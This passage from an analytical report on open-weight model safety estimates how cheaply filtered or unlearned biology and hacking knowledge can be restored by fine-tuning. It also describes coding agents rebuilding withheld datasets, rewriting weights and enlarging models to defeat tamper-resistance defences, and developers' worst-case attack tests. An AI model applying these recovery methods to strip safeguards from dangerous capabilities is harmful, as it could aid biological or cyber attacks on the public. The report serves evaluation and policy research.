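| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | under 0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

The study itself gives the price of $47–79. The other prices apply its rates to its computing figures.

The cost rises with model size, but even the top figure is less than the price of a textbook. That figure may also overstate the cost that matters for security, because the masked-letter figures are for the slowest group to recover, which consists of viruses that infect bacteria and viruses without a clear classification. Another test group, defined by official lists of dangerous pathogens, took 1.2–1.7 exaFLOPs to recover at 650 million parameters, or about $4–6.

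The attacker also sacrificed little performance. At 650 million parameters, recovery closed a loss gap of 0.36–0.44 on viral proteins while raising loss on non-viral ones by only 0.011–0.026. At 3 billion, the team then trained both the recovered model and its twin on laboratory measurements, and the two performed almost equally well.

These prices could be too high or too low. The team trained each model once, for 150,000 steps instead of the 500,000 used for the original ESM-2 models. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so a fully trained model might cost more to restore. But they tried only one kind of attack, retraining all the weights, and they think cheaper ones are plausible. They also don't translate the scores into an ability to cause harm.

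### The same sum for two language models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, using 305 million tokens. By the formula, this takes 12.6 exaFLOPs, which is about 10 hours on one H100, or $42.

Maiwald and colleagues reach nearly the same answer from the recorded running time of 17 hours on two chips. They assume this covers all four runs of the attack, which puts one run that changes all the weights at about 10 chip-hours. At $5 an hour for the newer chip that O'Brien's team used, that run would cost $50. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170.

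They treat $50 as the price of reversing the safeguard. But O'Brien's team did not report a point at which the knowledge was fully recovered, so $50 is the price of the attack, and full recovery may cost more. The difference probably matters little to a determined attacker because, as the team points out, someone able to run 100 training steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more at very little extra cost.

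Suppression during pretraining, the *DETER* method, raised the retraining needed at 1 billion parameters about twentyfold, but it still costs little to undo. Glarou and Jaggi give no prices, so the estimates here are worked out from their token counts. With filtering alone, the attack takes about two seconds on one H100. With suppression, it takes 38 seconds, which is less time than setting up the rented chip would take, and costs about four cents.

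That attack restored only the model's ability to predict medical papers. But even the team's longest attack on the same model, which used about 16 million tokens, took about five minutes by the same calculation and cost 33 cents.

A twentyfold improvement is a real scientific result and may lead to something better, but it is a weak barrier when removing the safeguard still costs only four cents. Raising that cost to $10,000 would take a further increase of about 230,000-fold. A developer who describes a safeguard as many times harder to remove should also state how much removing it costs.

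All these prices are for a single successful run. Real attackers would also have to pay for failed runs, and they wouldn't know the best settings in advance. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 versions of each attack in *TamperBench*. Forty runs at $50 each would cost $2,000, which many individuals could afford.

### The text an attacker needs

If computing is this cheap, the protection may have to come from something else, such as the difficulty of getting good training text, which O'Brien and colleagues think could become the main bottleneck. They cite the more than $200,000 spent on the WMDP materials, and infer that collecting text for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time.

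That figure does not fit the argument very well. Li and colleagues give it as the cost of developing the exam, which works out at about $48 for each of its 4,157 questions. The attack used a collection of 24,453 existing papers from PubMed. Somebody had to choose the papers but did not have to pay for writing them. O'Brien's team spent nothing on assembling the collection because it already existed.

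The argument is stronger for knowledge that no paper sets out. The WMDP material deliberately excludes anything truly hazardous. More hazardous text may be unpublished, scattered or wrong, and an attacker without training in the field might not spot the errors. O'Brien's team concede that nobody knows how the effort put into collecting such text relates to how much a model learns from it. At present, the cost of data could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than all the other costs combined, depending on the subject.

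Maiwald and colleagues exclude the cost of finding and sorting protein sequences from their estimate because most of the relevant data are public. The barrier that O'Brien's team hope for is therefore largely missing for such data. About 46% of the models in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* share their training data, while only 1.4% of those that are not large language models have any safeguard.

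Data can be expensive to produce and still cost an attacker nothing. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices. The archive of structures it learned from represents decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion, but anyone can download it. Controlling access protects a dataset, but it is too late to do that for data already published. Righetti and colleagues therefore want controls on new datasets, particularly those on variants of viruses from families likely to cause pandemics.

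The protein experiments give this idea some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only certain viral families from a 650-million-parameter model's training data, its performance fell mostly on those families. Training on other viruses did not make up for the missing data, so an attacker who wanted to restore performance on one family would need data on that family.

However, an attacker with no viral data could recover part of the ability that the filter had removed. The team also fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded. The model then closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of measurements. It still trailed an otherwise identical unfiltered model that had received the same training.

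### How much skill coding agents supply

Somebody has to prepare the data, configure the rented chips and notice when a run has gone wrong. Until recently, this work required an engineer, and for a biological model, one who knew some biology. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs over many steps, can now do a good part of it.

The clearest case is Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, but Black, Pannu and colleagues (2025) partly restored the missing ability by fine-tuning. Wei, Che and colleagues also recovered filtered knowledge, by fine-tuning and by probing (reading information out of a model's internal activity), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). Scale AI, a partner in the second study, suggests that harmful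 knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers despite the filter.

Black is a specialist, and his team's version took him several weeks. In March 2026 his co-author Kamile Lukosiute repeated it over a weekend with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. She had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology. Righetti and colleagues put the cost at about $760 for the chips and the agent. The agent worked out that the earlier team had withheld its dataset, and asked whether to write to them or rebuild it from public sources. It rebuilt the dataset when told to, and did not refuse at any point.

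The recovery was only partial. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on the viral sequences used for training, and from 3.60 to 3.09 on sequences kept back for testing. There were so few test sequences that the second drop could be chance (p = 0.10). The run stopped before the model had finished improving, so a longer one might have shown whether that drop was real. There is no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, so nobody can say how close the model came to matching one.

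The comparison with Black's several weeks is also loose. Lukosiute's agent could use fine-tuning code that other researchers had published in the meantime, and there was no control in which someone attempted the task without an agent. The agent also made mistakes. It first removed a corrupted sequence from the data, but Lukosiute had rented too small a disk and had to relaunch the machine, after which no memory of the first run remained. The agent then prepared the data again without removing the sequence, and she did not notice.

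The experiment shows that an engineer can now do this without their own biology expertise, and can hand over much of the engineering too. It doesn't show that a person with no technical background could. The team thinks the restored model adds little danger, because other public models already do better at the relevant tasks. The $760 covers a weekend of actual work, including false starts and agent fees. That is about ten times the protein study's highest estimate, though the model and data were different.

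An attacker could also skip the safeguarded model and have an agent build a replacement. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three published biological design tools. Each agent had 12 hours, one modest chip and no internet access. It received the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the original paper.

The agents did well on the two simpler tools, where attempts cost about $13 and $19 on average. The second, ProteinMPNN, designs protein sequences to fit a given shape. With the full paper, Claude Opus 5's best version reached 112.5% of the original's score. The open-weight agents Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 reached 97.7% and 82.4%. A score above 100% doesn't make the copy a better tool, because the agents were aiming at one measure. They may also have remembered some of the published code.

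None of the agents clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highly only because it returned known structures from a table instead of designing new ones. Skill is therefore still a barrier to reproducing the harder tools, at least for agents given half a day and one small chip.

The results for the open-weight agents matter most for a release decision. Claude Fable 5 refused the tasks, but refusals by commercial agents offer limited protection when an attacker can download an agent that does nearly as well. All the agents received their training data ready-made, so the experiment did not test how well they would find it. In Lukosiute's case, the agent also found the data.

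### Models a hundred times larger

Many open-weight models are far bigger than any in these filtering experiments, and nobody has published a comparable recovery cost for one with hundreds of billions of parameters. In the formula, N is known for such a model, but D, the number of tokens needed for recovery, is not.

The table below gives rough prices for recovering the knowledge in a model with 300 billion parameters, under different guesses about D. These prices are extrapolated from the published figures, and none of the teams made these estimates itself.

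| Assumption | Price at 300 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| The attack uses 305 million tokens, as in O'Brien and colleagues | about $1,800 |
| Tokens keep rising with size as in Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models | about $930 |
| Computing keeps rising as in the protein models between 650 million and 3 billion parameters | about $1,300–16,000 |

The range in the last row is wide because the measurements behind it are coarse. The computing needed rose between threefold and sixfold between those two sizes, and that uncertainty compounds over a hundredfold increase in size. The rise was much steeper between 150 million and 650 million parameters, at least about ninefold. If the slowdown is real and continues, the true figure would be near the bottom of the range or below it.

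The studies also disagree about whether D rises or falls with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. The protein team had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens because they learn more from each step. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had left them so much further behind that they still needed more tokens. The token counts for the team's two largest models overlap, however, at roughly 1 billion for the smaller and 0.8 to 1.3 billion for the larger, so the increase in cost between the two may come entirely from model size.

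Many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only that fraction, which could cut the cost several times over. But very large models also need far more memory, which raises the cost. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so changing all the weights of a 300-billion-parameter model would fill the memory of about 60 H100s. Running that many together is harder than running one, although an attacker who trains only a small set of added weights needs many fewer.

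Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle with much larger models. Based on the figures above, the cost would deter someone with a few hundred dollars, but not a group that could already afford a laboratory.

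## Whether any measurement can guarantee a minimum recovery cost

Every published recovery cost comes from an attack that somebody ran. If one team restores a filtered protein model for $79, an attacker can do it for the same amount, and possibly for less with a better method. Showing that a model meets a rule setting a minimum recovery cost of $10,000 requires evidence that no attack costs less. Only a proof, or some property of the released weights that reliably predicts how long retraining takes, could provide that evidence.

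A measurement showing that a model's weights hold little or no information about the dangerous subject, as should be the case after filtering, doesn't guarantee that the model will relearn the subject slowly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved this in October in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

### Recovery time and certificates

They define recovery time as the first training step at which the model's loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold:

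τ = min { t : L(θ_t) ≤ ε }

Here θ_t is the model's weights after t steps, L is the loss on the target data and ε is the threshold. If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite.

A certificate is a lower bound on recovery time, calculated from something the developer can measure at release:

B(γ) ≤ τ

The measured property is γ, and B converts it into a number of steps. A certificate of 5,000 would mean that the attack cannot succeed in fewer than 5,000 steps.

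How useful a certificate is depends on which attacks it covers. An attack-relative certificate holds for one fully specified attack, with a given training method, step size and choice of weights to change. It doesn't cover an attacker who alters any of these. A robust certificate holds for a family of attacks, so the minimum it guarantees can be no higher than the recovery time of the fastest attack in that family. A regulator would want a robust certificate, but even that counts only training steps. Any work the attacker does on the weights beforehand has to be counted separately.

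### Why zero information does not mean slow recovery

Mutual information measures, usually in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a photograph of a fair coin after a toss carries one bit about how it landed. Mutual information is zero when the two things are unrelated, as with a photograph of a different coin.

For filtering, the relevant quantity is how much information the weights contain about the excluded documents, which is zero if those documents had no influence on training. For unlearning, it is how much information the model's internal activity contains about the correct answers. If that is zero, no method of reading the activity can identify the correct answers better than guessing.

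Even with a measurement of zero, a filtered model may have learned much of what the harmful task requires from the text that stayed in its training data, because the measure tracks only the documents the developer left out.

The central argument starts from the fact that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two numbers in turn. The pair 2 and 3 gives the same output as the pair 6 and 1, and both carry the same information. But training adjusts each number separately, and a small step at the same learning rate changes the product nearly three times as much for 6 and 1.

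A certificate based on information alone has to assign the same number of steps to every version of the same function. That number must hold for the fastest version, so the certificate can't guarantee more steps than recovery from that version takes. This limit would matter little if recovery were slow for every version.

Rosati and colleagues therefore constructed a case where recovery takes as little training as possible. The model's output is a·x, where the input x is either +1 or −1 and the right answer is x itself. The developer releases the model with a = 0. No harmful data went into it, and it outputs zero for every input, which reveals nothing about the answer. One training step of size 1 moves a to 1, which makes every answer correct. So a certificate that applies to all models with zero information can't guarantee that recovery takes more than one step.

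The case is artificial, since the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it to the output. Real models could be in a partly similar position if they have already learned most of a dangerous subject's concepts from permitted science. In a variant where the output is a·b·x and a and b are both zero, the information is again zero, but ordinary training never changes the model, so the same measurement can accompany either instant recovery or no recovery.

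#### A model with one parameter

Another example in the paper shows that recovery time can differ even when a model keeps all its information about the harmful data. The model is a single number θ, which starts at 0. One harmful example pulls it towards a target y, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and safe examples pull it towards 0. The loss on the harmful example is ½(θ − y)². With a step size of 0.5, each example moves θ halfway to its target.

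Take y = +1, an attacker who also uses a step size of 0.5, and a recovery threshold of 0.01. The paper's formulas then give these losses on the harmful example:

| Training history | θ at release | Loss at release | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful example seen last | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 | – |
| Harmful example, then three safe ones | 0.0625 | 0.439 | 0.110 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
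| Harmful example never seen | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 |

The first model recovers in two steps and the second in three, although both hold the full bit of information about the harmful example, because the sign of θ still shows whether the target was +1 or −1. The third model holds no information about it and also takes three steps, so here leaving the example out gives no more protection than following it with three safe ones.

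The difference is only one step, and it comes entirely from where each model starts, since all three learn at the same rate. The example proves a logical point but does not show how large the effect would be in a language model. The team did see a similar trend in a language model with 160 million parameters. They kept the amount of training on a target task fixed and varied when in the run it took place. The later this training came, the faster the model tended to relearn the task afterwards. They did not measure the information in those models.

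### A test on the filtered biology models

Rosati and colleagues then applied the argument to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the strongly filtered one. They rewrote some of each model's weights without changing any of its answers. This requires only one pass over those weights, with no data or training.

The attack was short. They fine-tuned all the weights for 293 updates on 1,172 questions from the WMDP biology exam, four at a time, and kept back 100 other questions for testing. They ran each version three times with the questions in different orders:

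| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Median updates to first reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rewriting eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage. Rewriting the unfiltered model in the other direction made it look more resistant than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the biology. The paper concludes that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts" of how the models were written down, and that filtering may add little or no resistance.

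The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. On the held-back questions, rewriting closed about three-fifths of the gap and left the filtered model six points behind the unfiltered one. These questions matter more to an attacker than the training questions, because he supplied the answers to those and presumably wants the model to know things he doesn't. But with only 100 questions, a score near 55% has a standard error of about five points, and repeating the run on the same 100 does not reduce it. The remaining gap and much of the improvement could therefore be due to chance.

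The comparison is also uneven, because the team reported a faster version only of the filtered model. By the paper's own reasoning, a fair test compares the fastest version of each model. If rewriting would speed up the unfiltered model too, the gap might reopen.

The kind of attack also matters. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific papers for 10,000 steps, whereas this attack used the exam's own questions and format. The new test did not use the stricter versions of the exam, and the released filtered model scored 45.3%, about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer.

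However, an attacker doesn't need to match an unfiltered model that has also had extra training. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the standard exam before any attack, and the rewritten filtered model reached 54.0% on the held-back questions. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a very short attack may bring a filtered model close to an unfiltered one on this exam.

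#### Rewriting or a badly chosen step size

This attack uses plain gradient descent, which applies one fixed step size to every weight, so its speed depends heavily on how the weights are written. Most fine-tuning uses methods that adapt the step for each weight, and a competent attacker would try several settings. Choosing a better step size might have achieved some of what rewriting the weights did here.

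In another experiment from the paper, the team attached a small news classifier to a language model and prepared 14 versions of it, all with identical outputs that revealed nothing about the right category. At one fixed step size, the fastest version typically relearned the task in a single step, a slower one took about 306 steps, and several had not recovered after 500. Yet for every version except one, adjusting the step size would make training follow exactly the same course as the fastest version's.

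*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also reports that step size made a large difference to the filtered biology model. At one step size, the model had reached only 47.6% on the biology exam after 510 steps, but at three times that size it passed 60% after about 126 steps. A tester who tried only the smaller step size could have reported that the safeguard held.

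That result is also some evidence in favor of filtering. At the larger step size, a model treated with the unlearning method RMU passed 60% after about 23 steps, and one treated with TAR after about 66. However, the unlearned models started from a more capable Llama model, so we can't attribute the whole difference to filtering.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested several step sizes in a smaller experiment. They used unlearning to suppress two news categories in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and rewriting then cut recovery from 280 steps to 25. This was a single pair of runs, and both did best at the largest step size tried, so a wider search might have narrowed the difference. In the same experiment, a model never trained on the news task learned the two categories in about 75 steps, compared with about 252 for the unlearned models. This reverses the usual ranking, in which never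 learning a subject protects better than unlearning it. But the untrained model was also much worse at the categories it was supposed to handle, so the models were not equally useful.

O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They had conceded in their original paper that stronger attacks were likely, which is consistent with these results. Other researchers have continued to treat filtering as the better safeguard. In November, a month after the critique, Glarou and Jaggi described it as substantially more durable than unlearning. Their search for the fastest attack settings addresses part of the problem but does not cover every way of rewriting the weights. It is not known whether their twentyfold gain from suppression would survive rewriting.

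For now, filtering's measured advantage seems to depend partly on the attack and on the form of the weights, but nobody has determined by how much. The critique's discussion section is closer to this view than its main claim is. It describes the result as a limit on what information can certify, and accepts that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack.

### Guarantees from slowing the training itself

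If information cannot provide a guarantee, a developer might instead try to control how fast the model can learn. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* explores doing this through curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Where the loss bends sharply, a large step overshoots, so training has to take smaller steps.

For the best methods that use only the slope of the loss, and assuming a bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps needed in the worst case is roughly:

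k ≈ d · √(2C / δ)

C is the maximum curvature, d is the distance from the starting weights to a solution, and δ is how close to the lowest possible loss the attacker wants to get. Raising the curvature a hundredfold multiplies the number of steps by ten.

The paper's defence, SpecDef, rewrites a model so that its answers stay the same but the curvature rises enormously. At strong enough settings, training broke down at every step size the team tried, both on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. Scores on general exams changed by at most one point, and preparing the larger model took less than 15 seconds. But the defence blocks all fine-tuning, harmless or harmful, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

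The defence also fails against an attacker who knows what the developer did. The team proved that such an attacker can restore normal training speed by enlarging the model. This favours the attacker, because the number of extra layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength, so the defender has to square the strength setting to double that number. In a test on a model that began with 360 million parameters, making the defence 100 times stronger raised the necessary enlargement from about fourfold to about tenfold. At the strongest setting, the attack needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary gaming graphics card can provide.

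Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore conclude that this class of defence cannot guarantee protection against determined attackers. They think it could still help prevent accidents, such as a company removing a model's safeguards while adapting it for customer service. For real security, they point to hardware checks and encryption, which would mean giving up full openness.

The proof covers defences that work by changing how fast a model trains. It doesn't establish how much protection comes from withholding facts. A guarantee of that protection would have to bound an attacker's progress at every step of every permitted attack. A single measurement at release is not enough, because the curvature and the model's internal features change during training.

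### What a measured cost can support

Until somebody proves a minimum recovery cost, a measured cost is an upper bound on the true one, set by the best attack anyone has tried. Further testing can lower this bound but cannot raise it. Maiwald and colleagues word their protein results to reflect this, reporting the computing "sufficient for recovery".

A measurement can therefore show that a model fails a standard, but cannot prove that it passes. If the standard requires recovery to cost at least $10,000 and an attack succeeds for $50, the model fails. If every attack fails after $10,000 of computing, the tester knows only that those attacks failed. That is still useful evidence, particularly when skilled outsiders with different methods ran the attacks. A standard can also require a safety margin to allow for untried attacks.

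A developer could also cheat by rewriting an unprotected model into a form that learns slowly, running a standard attack with fixed settings and reporting a high recovery cost. In the test above, the slowed unfiltered model would have shown a higher recovery cost than the filtered one on such a measure. A test that fixes the number of steps or the computing budget should therefore let the attacker choose the step size and training method, and rewrite the weights before training. The published result needs to list the attacks the testers tried, because the recovery cost is hard to interpret without them.

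Measuring the information in a model's weights might still guarantee that an attacker needs certain data, even though it can't guarantee a minimum number of training steps. If the weights reveal nothing about a fact, and nobody could infer it from anything else the model knows, then training can't produce it unless the attacker's data contain it, as they did in the one-step example above. A developer who filtered such a fact out of the training data could therefore promise that an attacker must find it elsewhere.

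Much dangerous knowledge is probably not isolated in this way. The filtered protein model, for instance, regained part of its ability to predict viral mutations from non-viral data alone. To guarantee anything about data, a developer would have to show that the missing knowledge does not follow from the science left in the model, which is harder than showing that a filter removed the documents.

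## Developers' tests of the worst an attacker could make of a model

A developer can test how dangerous its model would be after a capable attacker had worked on it, without settling how hard the dangerous knowledge is to recover. The developer attacks its own model before release, then compares the result with a level of danger it considers unacceptable and with models that anyone can already download. If even the attacked model adds little danger, it matters less how easy the attack was.

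Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only the version the developer publishes, which a determined attacker would change. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describes how OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025 and remains the fullest public account of such a test.

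### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

The team assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget, for example "7 figures USD in GPU hours". The assumed attacker could not afford to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but $1 million would pay for the $50 attack on the filtered biology models 20,000 times. The paper does not state what OpenAI spent on its own runs.

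OpenAI attacked gpt-oss mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. It used the same in-house software that it uses to train its commercial reasoning models. The team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without lowering the model's scores on general tests. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. It did not do the same for AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

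For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser while it worked, because browsing had substantially raised the biology scores of earlier OpenAI models. The training tasks came from public question sets, including the biology and chemistry parts of the WMDP exam, and from OpenAI's own collections. The team also took laboratory protocols from the internet, used o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, to insert errors into them, and trained gpt-oss to find the errors. Early trials had shown that the model fell furthest short of human experts at this task.

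They then compared the attacked model with a version of o3 that does not refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the results were:

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
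| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers to questions about biological threats | 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better than all |

For the last test, which was new, specialists with doctorates wrote out protocols that they had used and that nobody could find online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. This was also the test on which gpt-oss clearly outperformed the other open models, even before the attack.

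SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the attacked model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for that comparison.

OpenAI attacked only its own model, gpt-oss. The other open models were tested without extra training and usually without comparable tools, so the study understates what an attacker could make of them. The comparison is therefore cautious in one respect, because it overstates gpt-oss's lead after the attack, and even that lead was only modest.

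#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 exercises from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden string of text. They kept the professional-level exercises for testing. The attack raised the score on these slightly, by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an intruder has to chain many steps together. Without hints, none of the models completed any of them, so the results can't show which model was closer to being able to.

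The training may have achieved so little because the usual gains were unavailable. The model had never refused these exercises, did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early.

An attacker can also simply try again. If a model has a chance p of solving an exercise in one attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

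1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. Some exercises are much harder than others, so the overall success rate rises more slowly than the formula gives for an average exercise. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

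In cybersecurity, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, reasoning that even the best released models were well below OpenAI's danger level. The results are therefore evidence of how capable the model was in absolute terms, but they do not show how much capability it added beyond the open models of the time.

### What halving the biology data did

OpenAI had also reduced the dangerous material in gpt-oss's training data. It reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, and roughly halved the text it drew from several other biology datasets.

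To test the effect of halving gpt-oss's biology data, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After both were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well in biology. The team concluded that reducing the data had not easily improved safety. They added that an attacker might likewise gain little from brief extra training on biology text.

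This is weak evidence about filtering. A model that sees half as much text on a subject can still learn most of it, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove their target subject completely. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the filter for hazardous text, because the known difference between the two models was that one saw half as much text on the subject. And o4-mini was trained separately, so other differences could have hidden a modest effect.

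The suggestion about attackers is also hard to reconcile with the paper's list of limitations. There, the team accept that training on the documents that had been filtered out might raise the model's abilities beyond what reinforcement learning achieved, but they did not try it. In most recovery experiments, researchers attack filtered models by training them on text about the missing subject. OpenAI's "worst case" therefore leaves out the most obvious way to undo the filtering, one of the model's safeguards, although the web browser would have supplied some of the missing text.

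### Why OpenAI judged the release acceptable

OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's danger in biology as "High" if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. On absolute danger, OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the attacked gpt-oss performed below o3 overall. On marginal risk, other open models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount to the biological capability already available, but would not substantially advance it.

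The margin below High was fairly narrow. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method and described o3 as close to the High threshold. On OpenAI's earlier set of four biology tests, o3 beat the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA. Since the attacked gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, much of the case that gpt-oss was safe rested on its weakness at finding and diagnosing errors in laboratory work.

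OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would rate a model High, so nobody outside the company could check how close the model came. METR asked for clear criteria twice. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

METR's review improved the study. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI then reran ProtocolQA on a corrected version, because the earlier one had made models look too capable, and added the training on protocols with errors. OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, while METR's tally comes to eight. But METR could suggest only changes that fitted into 14 working days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its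 published account.

The paper's conclusion changed a little after release. The first version ended by noting that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The abstract of the version that Wallace and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 instead concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The evidence did not include any measurement of harm. It supports the narrower statement that the model scored about as well on most tests as others already available.

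### The assessment of Inkling

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, two weeks later. The next day, the company published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which explains how it decided to release them. Neither model was among the most capable available, so the main question was whether releasing their weights would add significantly to the danger from existing open-weight models.

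The company's own tests fell into three groups:

- knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of offensive hacking, and the ability to put it to use
- responses to a wide range of harmful requests, including when the model could use software tools
- harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, each paired with a harmless one that looked similar

On all of these, Inkling and Inkling-Small did about the same as other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage.

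The fine-tuning study in the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) was much narrower than OpenAI's. To estimate what the model could do without its safeguards, Inkling's developer used "refusal-suppressed variants", which it had trained to stop refusing but not to become better at biology or hacking. OpenAI did both, and found that the second kind of training accounted for part of the improvement in biology. The Inkling study therefore covers an attacker who wants the model's existing knowledge, but not one who is prepared to teach it more.

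Adding that kind of attack need not have been expensive. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token. By the earlier formula, the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, with 305 million tokens, would take about 75 exaFLOPs on Inkling, or roughly $250 at the same prices. Holding all the parameters in memory would add considerably to that cost, but Thinking Machines Lab already had the equipment because it sells fine-tuning of Inkling as a service.

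The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for Inkling-Small. The claim is plausible, since Inkling scored 29.7% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge, while the open-weight model GLM 5.2 scored 40.1%. But a general exam is only indirect evidence about dangerous skills, and neither model card gives scores for those skills, so readers can't tell whether Inkling was far below its rivals in biology or slightly above them.

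Incomplete reporting of this kind is common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' published chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a list of 23 criteria for good reporting. At least one developer had met 16 of the criteria fully or in part, but a typical test met far fewer.

### Other releases in 2026

Tests like OpenAI's have not become routine. The French company Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Between the preview and the release, cybersecurity firms, other vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. This is closer to a worst-case test than counting refusals. But Mistral kept changing the model. Before releasing the weights, it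 did three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which the company says massively improved the model's coding and defensive cybersecurity.

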